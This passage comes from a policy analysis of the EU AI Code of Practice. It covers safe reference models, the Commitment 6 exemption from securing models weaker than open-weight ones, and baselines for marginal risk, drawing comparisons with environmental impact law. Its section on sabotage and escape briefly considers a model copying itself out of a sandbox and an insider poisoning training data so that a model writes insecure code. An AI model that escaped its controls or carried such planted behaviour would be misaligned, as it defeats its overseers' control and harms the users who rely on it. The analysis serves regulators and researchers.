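In principle, the reference can be another company's model. But the Code assumes that a company has sufficient visibility into the reference model only if it developed that model or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves).

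A rival's closed model fits neither case. The company can read what the rival has published and test the model as a customer, but it can't see the parameters and often won't know how the safeguards work. It could still try to show that it knows enough, with a wide safety margin for what it doesn't know. In practice, OpenAI would find it much easier to compare a new model with one of its own than with one of Anthropic's.

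An open-weight model is an intermediate case. Anyone can download its parameters, but the developer may not have disclosed the training data or other information needed for a full assessment. A company can still test the model as much as it likes, so it may be able to show sufficient visibility even where the Code doesn't assume it.

The condition favours established companies, which have older models to use as references. A new company may have none, in which case it must bring in outside evaluators for its first model unless it can find a suitable open-weight reference. This disadvantage is reasonable, because a first assessment by a company with no record is the kind that most needs a second opinion.

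The condition also makes it harder for a company to pick the most dangerous model on the market and claim that its own is no worse. A company that wants a lenient standard must usually choose one of its own models, for which it is responsible.

### Whether a model that passed can become the next reference

Suppose outside evaluators tested model A. Its successor, model B, scored slightly higher but passed the comparison with A because the increase was minor. The company now wants to release model C and to compare it with B.

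It would gain from this mainly because B is slightly more capable than A. If B were weaker, A would be the easier standard to meet. The question therefore matters most where small increases could add up over several models.

Appendix 2.1 appears to allow B as a reference. To serve as a reference, a model from after July 2025 must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", its risks must be acceptable, and the AI Office must have its report. The Code requires companies to complete this process before every release, with no general exception for similarly safe models. The conditions for a reference don't exclude a model that passed by comparison.

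Appendix 2.2, however, suggests that B can't be a reference. If B lost its status, the company would have to make up for the duties it had skipped, "including completing all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. Under this wording, the skipped outside tests are parts of the full process, so B has not completed it.

A company could reply that B completed every part that applied to it. The Code uses "full process" in both senses, and neither passage mentions a chain of comparisons. But the Code requires signatories to read it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and this favours the stricter reading. The burden on the company is small, because it can compare C with A. If C is now too far above A to pass, that is a good reason to bring in outside evaluators again.

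The European Commission says signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to settle the question.

### How the rule changed during drafting

The concept grew out of a dispute over outside testing. The first draft of the Code, from late 2024, required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of every model with systemic risk, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Companies objected that there were still few qualified evaluators and that the rule could amount to prior approval. Other participants wanted outside testing to be mandatory.

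The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) offered a compromise by letting a company skip outside assessment of a risk if it had the expertise to assess that risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of systemic-risk models already on the EU market. This was a marginal-risk test with the whole market as the baseline, and the existing models did not have to be safe. A company could in principle have avoided outside assessment by comparing its model with a rival's dangerous one.

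One way to pass was to show that the new model was similar to one already on sale. The two had to match so closely in design, training, capabilities, safeguards and use that most AI safety researchers would expect "a very similar risk profile". A company in doubt could ask the AI Office. The company could also evaluate a similar model less thoroughly, and write a less detailed Model Report if the model was well behind the state of the art.

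The third draft came out on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies were to take account of "safe originator models" in their risk analysis and obtain outside assessments unless a model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". "Originator" suggests a model from which the company had derived the new one. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, welcomed the draft's effort to avoid duplicate work on derived models in its comments, *EU AI Act*.

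Others wanted fewer exemptions. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the process. They compared internal testing to letting companies write and grade their own exams, and pointed out that EU law requires third-party assessment even for syringes and boilers. They would have exempted a company only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor.

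The final Code includes an exemption much like theirs and gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. It also keeps the second draft's exemption for similar models, but the company must now compare its model with a particular reference model that it knows well and has no reason to think unsafe. It can no longer justify its model by pointing to a dangerous one already on the market. Only smaller companies still have the option of a less detailed report.

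However, the definition no longer includes the opinion of most safety researchers or the suggestion to ask the AI Office in case of doubt. The company now makes the first judgement itself.

The final version is easiest to defend in the case Campos describes, where outsiders have recently tested a large model and the company releases a weaker one with the same safeguards. A second round of outside tests would probably find little, and the scarce evaluators could test a more dangerous model instead. The argument is much weaker when the reference is an old model that no outsider has tested, but the company gets the same relief.

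### Use by signatories

Outsiders can't easily tell how often signatories use the concept, because Model Reports go to the AI Office and companies may not have to publish even a summary. Some companies may mention the concept in a public framework or a model card (a public description of a model and its tests), but a company's failure to mention it is poor evidence that the company hasn't relied on it.

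METR's template shows one way a company might write the concept into its rules. It has a separate section on similarly safe or safer models, and repeats the exceptions for outside access and six-monthly reassessment. But it is written for a hypothetical developer, and METR says it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

The AI Office could easily count how many Model Reports rely on a reference model, broken down by reference model and by risk. Publishing the totals would reveal no trade secrets and would show whether companies use the rule mostly for smaller versions of well-tested models or for cases that are harder to justify.

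## Why can a stronger open-weight model end the duty to secure a weaker one?

The Code contains a second comparison between models, with much looser conditions. Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a company to protect its models from theft and unauthorised access. It exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

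Appendix 2 rules out a reference model that the company has reason to think unsafe, and requires benchmarks, a safety margin and a written justification. The exemption in Commitment 6 has none of these conditions, so the open-weight model can be one that nobody has assessed or that criminals regularly use. The Code gives no method for deciding which model is inferior, and doesn't list a justification for the exemption among the contents of a Model Report. The company must keep track of its key decisions about risk, so the AI Office can find out how the company reached its conclusion, but only by asking.

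### What the company no longer has to do

Normally, a company must decide which attackers its protection should withstand, including hostile employees and an outside team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must keep a register of every device that holds the model's parameters, encrypt them, limit who can use them and check the backgrounds of staff with access, or achieve the same ends in other ways. These duties last until the company publishes the parameters or securely deletes them.

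Article 55 of the AI Act makes no exception for weaker models, so an exempt company might still have to persuade the AI Office that its protection was adequate. Most companies will also guard a model because it cost a lot to make. The exemption is more likely to affect expensive measures against skilled attackers than basic ones such as passwords and locks.

### The case for the exemption

A thief who steals a model gains nothing if a better one is available for download. The marginal risk of the theft is therefore zero against a baseline that includes the open-weight model, and the company could spend the money it would have used to secure the weaker model on protecting a more dangerous one. This argument holds even if the open-weight model is unsafe, because it concerns only what criminals can already get.

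An open-weight model's safeguards don't weaken the argument much, since people who run the model on their own computers can remove them, and some models have few safeguards to begin with. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It found that the model did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building attacks on the software inside a web browser (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

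Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes long simulated cyberattacks that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with several models. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that got about as far. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so criminals can keep using it.

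Commitment 6 appears to let companies measure security risks relative to open models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The brief finds it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety risks. Some companies' own policies contain similar clauses on security.

### Weaker at what?

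The Code does not define "inferior". An appendix lists fourteen kinds of capability that can be sources of systemic risk, including hacking, making weapons, deceiving people, evading human oversight and controlling physical systems. A company might claim the exemption if its model is weaker overall, or only if it is weaker in every one of these. Some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic, show how much depends on the choice:

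| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| High school mathematics competition | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% |
| Building attacks on a browser engine | 21.4% | 38.1% |

The open-weight model scored slightly higher on science and mathematics, though chance could explain the differences. On the browser attacks, its score was little more than half the closed model's. A developer that looked only at the science and mathematics results could call the closed model inferior and stop protecting it. Anyone who then stole it would have a much better hacking tool than GLM-5.2. CAISI ran these tests with the closed model's outer layer of safeguards switched off, which is also how a thief would probably run it.

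Overall rankings can mislead in the same way. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third on a general index of AI models, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. But British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A closed model that ranked fourth on the index could therefore be better at hacking than Kimi K3.

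The open-weight developer's own figures may not show whether its model is stronger. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI, using an unpublished software test it had written, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

The better reading is the stricter one, which requires the company's model to be weaker in every dangerous field. If it is stronger in even one, a thief gains something by stealing it, and the reason for the exemption no longer applies. The Code also refers to "at least one model", and its glossary limits the comparison to a single version of each, so a company can't combine an open-weight model that is better at biology with another that is better at hacking.

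However, criminals can combine models, and Williams and colleagues point out that two models with slightly different strengths could do more harm together than either could alone. So a stolen model might be useful to criminals even if it was weaker than an open-weight model in every field the company tested.

The glossary may also exclude some open-weight models. It defines "model" as one with systemic risk, so on a literal reading the open-weight model must have systemic risk too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both figures are below the AI Act's usual threshold of 10^25, although the Commission can designate smaller models. It would be odd if a company couldn't rely on these models because they fall below the threshold, since a thief has no reason to care how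 much computing power was used in training.

### Sabotage and escape

Commitment 6 also addresses dangers other than theft. A company must check its training data for signs of tampering, and it must run its models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. The exemption removes these duties too, although the argument about theft is a much weaker reason for removing them.

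Suppose an employee secretly alters a small model's training data so that the model writes insecure code for one bank. The bank uses the small model, so it is no safer when a stronger one is available for download. An exemption limited to measures against theft would have avoided this problem.

A model that copies itself out is a harder case because nobody may know where it is running. One more copy of a weaker model may add little risk when thousands of people already run a stronger one on their own computers, but those people chose to run it and can switch it off. Whether a model would try to escape also depends on its propensities, and Commitment 6 compares only capabilities.

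The Code's other duties still apply, and the company's safeguards against loss of control could include a sandbox. If someone steals the parameters, or the model copies itself outside the company's systems, the company must report this serious breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved.

The exemption might apply even during training. A half-trained flagship model is weaker than the best open-weight models, so on a literal reading the company need not protect it until it overtakes them. During that time, an intruder could tamper with the training data. The Code requires companies to consider a model's expected capabilities when they set their security goals, which suggests that the drafters wanted protection to start early. But that requirement is part of the Commitment from which the model would be exempt.

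### How long the duty lasts

The duty to protect a leading closed model ends when someone publishes the parameters of a better one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, using a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

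Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The duty probably lasts longer than these figures suggest. Kimi K3.1 Pro would not necessarily have ended the duty to protect Fable 5.1, because a closed model that ties with an open-weight one is not inferior to it. The duty also begins before a model's release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

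Other general measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, which combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The lag in hacking may be longer still. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities in October 2026, and that closed models had reached its level six to seven months earlier. But the lag varies with the kind of hacking. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short, narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI considered the longer figure weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests.

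CAISI found the opposite pattern for the same model. In overall capabilities, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from about six months earlier, but in hacking it matched one from only about four months earlier. So open-weight models are not always furthest behind in hacking.

Whether developers could have seen the test questions also matters. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers train open-weight models, deliberately or not, on material from the public tests. Part of the difference may also arise because some testers ran these models through outside hosting companies whose faults can lower the scores.

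If a company released the best closed model in the world on 1 January 2027, and open-weight models followed at the same pace, they would catch up on roughly these dates:

| Measure | Lag | Open-weight models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | 93 days | Early April 2027 |
| General index (Epoch AI) | 4 months | Early May |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | Mid-May |
| Overall capabilities (CAISI) | 6 months | Early July |
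| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months | Early May |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | Almost 7 months | Late July |
| Cyber index (Barry) | 6–7 months | July |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 8–10 months | September or October |

A company that chose the first measure could stop protecting its model about half a year earlier than one that used private benchmarks. Under the stricter reading of "inferior", a single open-weight model must be ahead in every dangerous field, so the date when protection can stop depends on the field in which open-weight models take longest to catch up.

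These lags all describe gaps that open-weight models have already closed, and a new model may keep its lead for longer. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If developers stopped publishing parameters, a company with a leading model might have to protect it until deleting it.

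An average can also be a poor guide to any one model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. In Epoch AI's table, Opus 4.1 scores 144.7, slightly below the 145.8 of an open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba published in July. If the Qwen model counts despite its small training run, Opus 4.1 would have been exempt from the day it came out. GPT-5 scores 150.0. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 scored lower in early 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 only on 20 April, more than eight months after GPT-5's release.

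Even these dates are uncertain. Epoch AI's range is 142 to 151 for Opus 4.1 and 142 to 153 for the Qwen model, so either could be stronger. The Code does not specify how sure a company must be that its model is weaker before it stops protecting it.

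## Do the two comparisons do the same job?

An assessor uses the EIA baseline to measure what a project would do to its surroundings. A company uses a safe reference model to find out how much outside scrutiny a new model needs. These are different jobs, and the two rules differ in other ways too:

| | Baseline in an EIA report | Safe reference model under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Things compared | A place with the project and the same place without it | A new model and an older one |
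| Time covered | The present, and the short, medium and long term | The two models as they are when the company compares them |
| Purpose | To measure the project's effects | To decide how much outside scrutiny is due |
| Who checks | A public authority, after hearing from the public, and a court if someone sues | The company, and later the AI Office if it chooses to |
| If the comparison is wrong | The authority can demand more information before it decides, and a court can review the decision | The company has six months to find another reference or carry out the duties it skipped |

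Two products can be equally safe and still do more harm together than one did alone. If a ferry company buys a second ferry with the same safety record as the first and doubles its crossings, it will have about twice as many accidents. Comparing the harbour with and without the new ferry would show this increase, but comparing the two ferries would not. Appendix 2 of the Code does not require the older model to leave the market when the new one arrives.

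Both models may also become more dangerous after the comparison, for instance because criminals learn to run many copies at once. The new model would still be no worse than the old one, so the company would have to notice the danger another way, such as through its monitoring after release.

The Code's comparison can still be useful. A company that only has to decide whether to bring in outside evaluators doesn't need a twenty-year forecast, and a quick test may be enough. But passing that test doesn't prove that the new model adds no risk to the world.

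EU environmental law does more than the Code to keep the checker independent. Article 9a of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011) requires the authority to avoid conflicts of interest. An authority that is building a road, for example, must separate that work from its assessment of the road. The nearest equivalent in the Code is a role inside the company that wants to release the model. The company must allocate responsibility properly, and it can show this partly by having an executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development.

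The remedies also differ. If someone builds a project without an EIA that the law required, the authorities must remedy this, for example by suspending or revoking the consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission Notice regarding application of the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive* (2021). In exceptional cases they may accept a late assessment, but it must cover the project's effects since completion as well as its future effects. Appendix 2 of the Code does not expressly require a company that catches up on skipped duties to assess past effects, although the rules on serious incidents would reveal some past harm.

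### Screening of changes to existing projects

The closest environmental counterpart of the safe reference model is screening, the step in which an authority decides whether a project needs an EIA. The two are most alike when someone wants to change or extend an existing project, because the authority then has to consider the change or extension alongside the existing project.

The original 1985 directive contained very little about such changes. According to the European Commission, the EU added them in two stages. Since 1997, Annex II has covered changes and extensions that may do significant harm (now point 13(a)), and these go through screening. Since 2003, a change that meets an Annex I threshold by itself has always needed an EIA (point 24).

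If the owner of a wind farm with twelve turbines wants to add two more, the owner sends the authority a description of the whole project, its location, the parts of the environment it is likely to affect and what is known about those effects. The owner can also offer measures to prevent harm, such as placing a turbine further from a nest.

The authority then applies the criteria in Annex III, which cover three subjects:

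- **The project:** its overall size, pollution, accident risk, and cumulation with other existing or approved projects.
- **The location:** how sensitive it is, including whether it is a protected area or already fails to meet EU environmental standards.
- **The impact:** its size, probability, duration and reversibility, and whether the developer could effectively reduce it.

Two extra turbines might therefore need an EIA beside a harrier's nest but not on an industrial estate. Member states can also set thresholds, so that very small projects skip screening and large ones go straight to an EIA.

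The authority normally has 90 days from receiving all the information to decide whether an EIA is necessary. It must publish its decision and the main reasons for it, with reference to Annex III, even if it decides against an EIA. Courts can review the decision.

### How far the parallel holds

Screening and the Code's comparison both save effort on cases that seem unlikely to need a full examination, and both rely on information from the party that wants to go ahead. Neither depends on size alone. In a case about Liège airport, the Court of Justice held that works including a control tower and new runway exits can count as a modification of the airport even if they do not lengthen the runway, particularly if they are meant to increase air traffic significantly. Similarly, a new model with no more knowledge than the old one can fail the Code's comparison because it has more powerful tools.

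However, similarity can have opposite consequences under the two rules. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled on a Belgian law that allowed two nuclear power stations at Doel to produce electricity for about ten more years. One had already shut down, and the plan included major upgrades budgeted at €700 million. Annex I has no size threshold for nuclear power stations, so the court considered whether the change could harm the environment about as much as the original project. It found the risks comparable to those when the stations first opened, so the plan in principle needed a full EIA.

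Under the Code, a new model with risks similar to the old one's gets less scrutiny, because the Code compares the whole new model with the whole old one, and similar risks count as hardly any change. The court instead compared the change itself with the original project, and a change as risky as the original project is a very large change.

This matters when an old risk would otherwise end. Suppose the twelve turbines are worn out and kill two harriers a year. The owner wants to replace them with twelve similar turbines, which would also kill two a year. By the Code's method, the new wind farm is similarly safe. But over 25 years it would kill fifty harriers that would have lived if the old turbines had been taken down and not replaced. An authority could reasonably call that a significant effect and require an EIA. A new AI model can likewise prolong a risk that would have ended when the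 company retired its old model.

In screening under Annex III, existing damage is a reason to examine a new project more closely, because an area that already fails to meet environmental standards counts as more sensitive. Under Commitment 6 of the Code, by contrast, a dangerous open-weight model already in circulation can end a company's duty to secure a weaker one.

The Code is stricter than screening in two respects. First, a developer who passes screening doesn't have to write an EIA report, whereas a company with a similarly safe model must still assess it internally and submit a Model Report. Second, screening applies only to physical works, so renewing an airport's operating permit is not a "project" if nobody alters the site. Under the Code, a company may have to update its Model Report when people start using the model differently, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

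The Code most clearly lacks a published decision by someone other than the applicant. A short statement naming the reference model and the main reasons for relying on it would give outsiders something to challenge.

### What the Code has instead of a baseline

Like the safe reference model, several other provisions of the Code require a company to consider more than its new model, and they serve part of the purpose of an EIA baseline.

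Measure 3.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to a description of the present. For each systemic risk, the company must gather information that does not depend on its own model, using methods such as market analyses of what other models can do, databases of past incidents and interviews with experts. It must use the results to design its tests and estimate the risk. A conscientious company could write a good baseline scenario from this material. But the market analysis is only an example of a suitable method, and the company doesn't have to report how high the risk already is.

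The Code's definitions of particular risks also imply a comparison. Cyber offence, for example, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This could mean that the barriers are lower than they are today, or lower than they would be without the model. The Code does not specify which.

Measure 3.1 suggests forecasting general trends, such as how efficiently developers use computing power. Recital (g), on the precautionary principle, adds that companies should extrapolate current rates of adoption and research when they identify systemic risks. Extrapolating helps them notice a danger early, but it doesn't require them to work out what would happen without a particular model.

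Measure 1.1 more specifically requires a company to estimate, in its Framework, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. For instance, the company might write that there is an even chance of this by the middle of 2027. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties, and may use forecasts it has made with other companies. But the estimate covers only the company's own models, not the surroundings they could affect, which an environmental baseline would describe.

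Measure 7.5 of the Code is the closest to an EIA's concern with effects on the surroundings. It requires the Model Report to help the AI Office understand whether the model's development, release or use materially changes the "systemic risk landscape". Its four examples of what to include are all technical, such as a much more efficient model design or a way to spread training across many sites. None concerns how many people could already carry out an attack and how many more could do so after the release.

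So a company can comply with all these provisions without stating how much risk it expects if it does not release the model. Suppose a Model Report gives a 3% chance per year that criminals will use the model to shut down a hospital. The AI Office can't tell from this figure whether releasing the model would raise the total chance of such an attack by three percentage points or leave it unchanged because the criminals would otherwise have used another model. Withholding the model would prevent attacks in the first case, but in the second, preventing them would require measures that also covered the other models.

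### A standard that moves with the frontier

The AI Act also compares models with one another. It limits systemic risk to risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the best models improve, a model needs greater capabilities to fall under the rules. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission does not consider this level fixed.

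The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. At the same time, it can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The company's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and end if the Commission accepts it. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because a model with good safeguards still has risks that someone must keep assessing.

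Suppose a company released one of the world's best models in 2025, so Article 55 applied to it. In 2028, another company trains a model with the same abilities. By then it is far behind the frontier, so the Commission might agree to exempt it. But the second model could help a criminal as much as the first, unless defences have improved since.

The thresholds in Annex I of the EIA Directive do not change in this way. A farm with places for more than 85,000 broiler chickens needs an EIA, even if other farms are much larger.

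A practical reason for a moving standard is that the AI Office has limited staff. As training gets cheaper, a fixed level of capability would eventually cover a great many models, including some from very small companies, and the Office could not examine them all closely. But that doesn't mean the older capabilities have become harmless.

The computing threshold stays the same until the European Commission changes it, which the Commission says it must do when technological developments require it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for the year. Before enforcement began in August 2026, MLex, a regulatory news service, later reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold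 would remove the presumption for some new models, including some as capable as models the rules already cover.

For models already on the market, the standard seems to change much less. The European Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, and treats it as the same model throughout its life. If the Commission has individually designated a model as having systemic risk, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The guidelines describe no such procedure for a model that met the computing threshold but is no longer among the most advanced.

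Models released before August 2025 get extra time to comply, but their age does not exempt them. Their providers don't have to retrain them if that is impossible or if the necessary information about the training data is missing, but they must disclose and justify such cases.

A flagship model from 2024 could therefore still be subject to the rules in 2028, while an equally capable new model would be exempt. The older model's developer might reasonably complain, but the exemption is harder to defend than the continued regulation, because the older model is no less dangerous now that better ones exist.

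### When the future is getting worse

Copying the EIA rule and requiring a future baseline for each new model might fill the gap in the Code, but it could also hide a harm from the model. For the planned road, the future baseline revealed a harm that the comparison with today's air had hidden.

Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on a hospital in the coming year is 2% with the models now available, and would be 5% if a company released its new model. If the company held the model back, the chance would still rise to 4.5%, because rivals are expected to release similar models within months. The release therefore adds 3 percentage points compared with today's models, but only half a point compared with the future baseline.

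The results differ because cars were getting cleaner, so the air would have improved without the road. A future baseline makes a project look worse when conditions would have improved without it. AI models are becoming more capable, so the risk may rise whether or not any one company releases its model, and in that case a future baseline would make the release look better.

EIA law limits this problem by requiring developers to report their project's combined effects with existing and approved projects. An assessor can find out which wind farms have permission. AI models need no such permission, so a company would have to guess what its rivals will release. Even if those releases ought to count, the company would have an interest in predicting many dangerous releases, because its own model would then appear to add less risk.

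## What is marginal risk measured against?

Marginal risk is the risk with a new model minus the risk under a baseline, so the same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on the baseline. Williams and colleagues describe several possible baselines: a situation without AI, the technology of a fixed year, the company's previous model, a competitor's model, and human performance on the same task.

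### One attack and five baselines

Suppose a gang tries to shut down a town's water pumps over the internet. An attempt has a 1% chance of success without AI, 4% with the best existing model, which belongs to a competitor, and 5% with the new model. The absolute risk is 5% per attempt. The marginal risk is 4 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 1 point compared with existing models. With a few more invented figures, the other baselines give other answers:

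| Baseline | Chance of success under the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 4 points |
| Technology of 2023 | 2% | 3 points |
| The company's previous model | 3% | 2 points |
| The competitor's model | 4% | 1 point |
| A skilled human hacker | 9% | −4 points |

Someone who wants the new model to look dangerous can truthfully report that it makes success five times as likely, while someone who wants to release it can report the same increase as one percentage point. A reader who doesn't know the baseline learns very little from either figure.

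The negative figure in the last row means only that the gang would do better with a professional hacker than with the model, not that the model is harmless. Most gangs can't find or afford a professional hacker, and they still gain from the model. Human performance is a useful baseline for testing whether a model could replace an expert, but a poor guide to how much harm the model would add.

A company's previous model is usually the easiest baseline to test a new model against, because the company has full access to both. The safe reference model in the EU Code will normally be a previous model from the same company.

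All these figures are chances per attempt. The danger to the town also depends on the number of attempts. With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.8 with existing models to 1 with the new one, a marginal risk of 0.2 attacks a year. If the new model is so easy to use that the number of attempts doubles, the expected number rises to 2, and the marginal risk is 1.2 attacks a year, six times as high.

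In EIA terms, existing models belong to the baseline scenario because they are part of the present state of the world. A baseline of no AI has no equivalent in Annex IV. Using one would be like comparing a new motorway with the valley before it had any roads. None of the five is a future baseline, since none describes what would happen if the company withheld the model.

### How the choice of baseline became an issue

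Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through a dispute over open-weight models. Some people wanted to restrict these models because criminals could misuse them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that critics also had to show that the models increased the risk beyond what existing technology, such as web search, already posed.

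Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. The assessor identifies the threat, then describes the existing risk without open models and the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of marginal risk, considers how easily people could defend themselves against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They compared earlier research with these steps and found that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

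That was a criticism of the evidence, and it supported neither side's estimate of the danger. It also concerned one class of models when AI was much weaker. Companies have since applied the same subtraction to closed models and to their own safeguards, where the baseline is less obvious.

A limit on risk can also depend on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits set directly on the level of risk. Its examples from other industries are absolute. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

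Their example for AI, by contrast, limits an increase in risk. The chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Such a limit is incomplete without a baseline. In the water pump case, a limit of 2 percentage points would block the new model if the baseline is a world without AI and allow it if the baseline includes existing models.

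Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide such questions alone. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, and using risk limits to help set them. This is sensible, but it can hide the baseline, because the finished threshold lists abilities and readers may not be able to tell which existing technology was taken for granted when it was set.

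*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reduces the choice of baseline to two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they did not consistently specify which type they used.

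They worried most about a shift towards post-AI baselines, under which each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They recommended that developers name their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high. A company could name its baseline in one sentence, so it is hard to think of a good reason not to.

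The term "pre-AI" can be misleading for a 2023 baseline, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons, a task that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of leading specialists. A footnote gives as an example of "otherwise" a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. This fixes the baseline in time, so it does not rise with each new release, but the baseline includes whatever help GPT-4 could give.

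The field still has not settled on common rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes the lack of a stable scientific consensus and finds that new safety practices for advanced AI often depart from established risk management. In the established process, an organisation sets its criteria for judging risk during planning, before any analysis. If companies chose their baselines at that stage, they could not pick them to suit their test results.

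### Why measure a difference at all?

The best reason to use marginal risk is that absolute risk is often impossible to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence about those that AI might cause. To estimate the absolute risk of an AI-assisted biological attack, a company would have to know how many people want to carry one out, how many of them have a laboratory, and how often the police catch them in time, none of which it knows.

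A comparison avoids some of the problem, because the same unknowns affect both sides. If the new model raises an attempt's chance of success from 4% to 5%, successful attacks become a quarter more frequent whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. But there are 0.1 extra successful attacks a year in the first case and 10 in the second. So the company can know the ratio without knowing the amount of harm, which matters for deciding how much to spend on protection.

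Measuring marginal risk also avoids blaming a model for what people could do without it. People can learn how a disease spreads from almost any chatbot, but they can also learn it at a library. If a company counted every dangerous fact its model could provide, it would have to restrict much ordinary science teaching for very little gain in safety. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues were clearly right about this, and their argument supports using some baseline in every assessment of misuse. It doesn't settle whether that baseline should include other AI models, which, unlike search engines, can be hazards that AI companies recently created.

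### Novices in a laboratory

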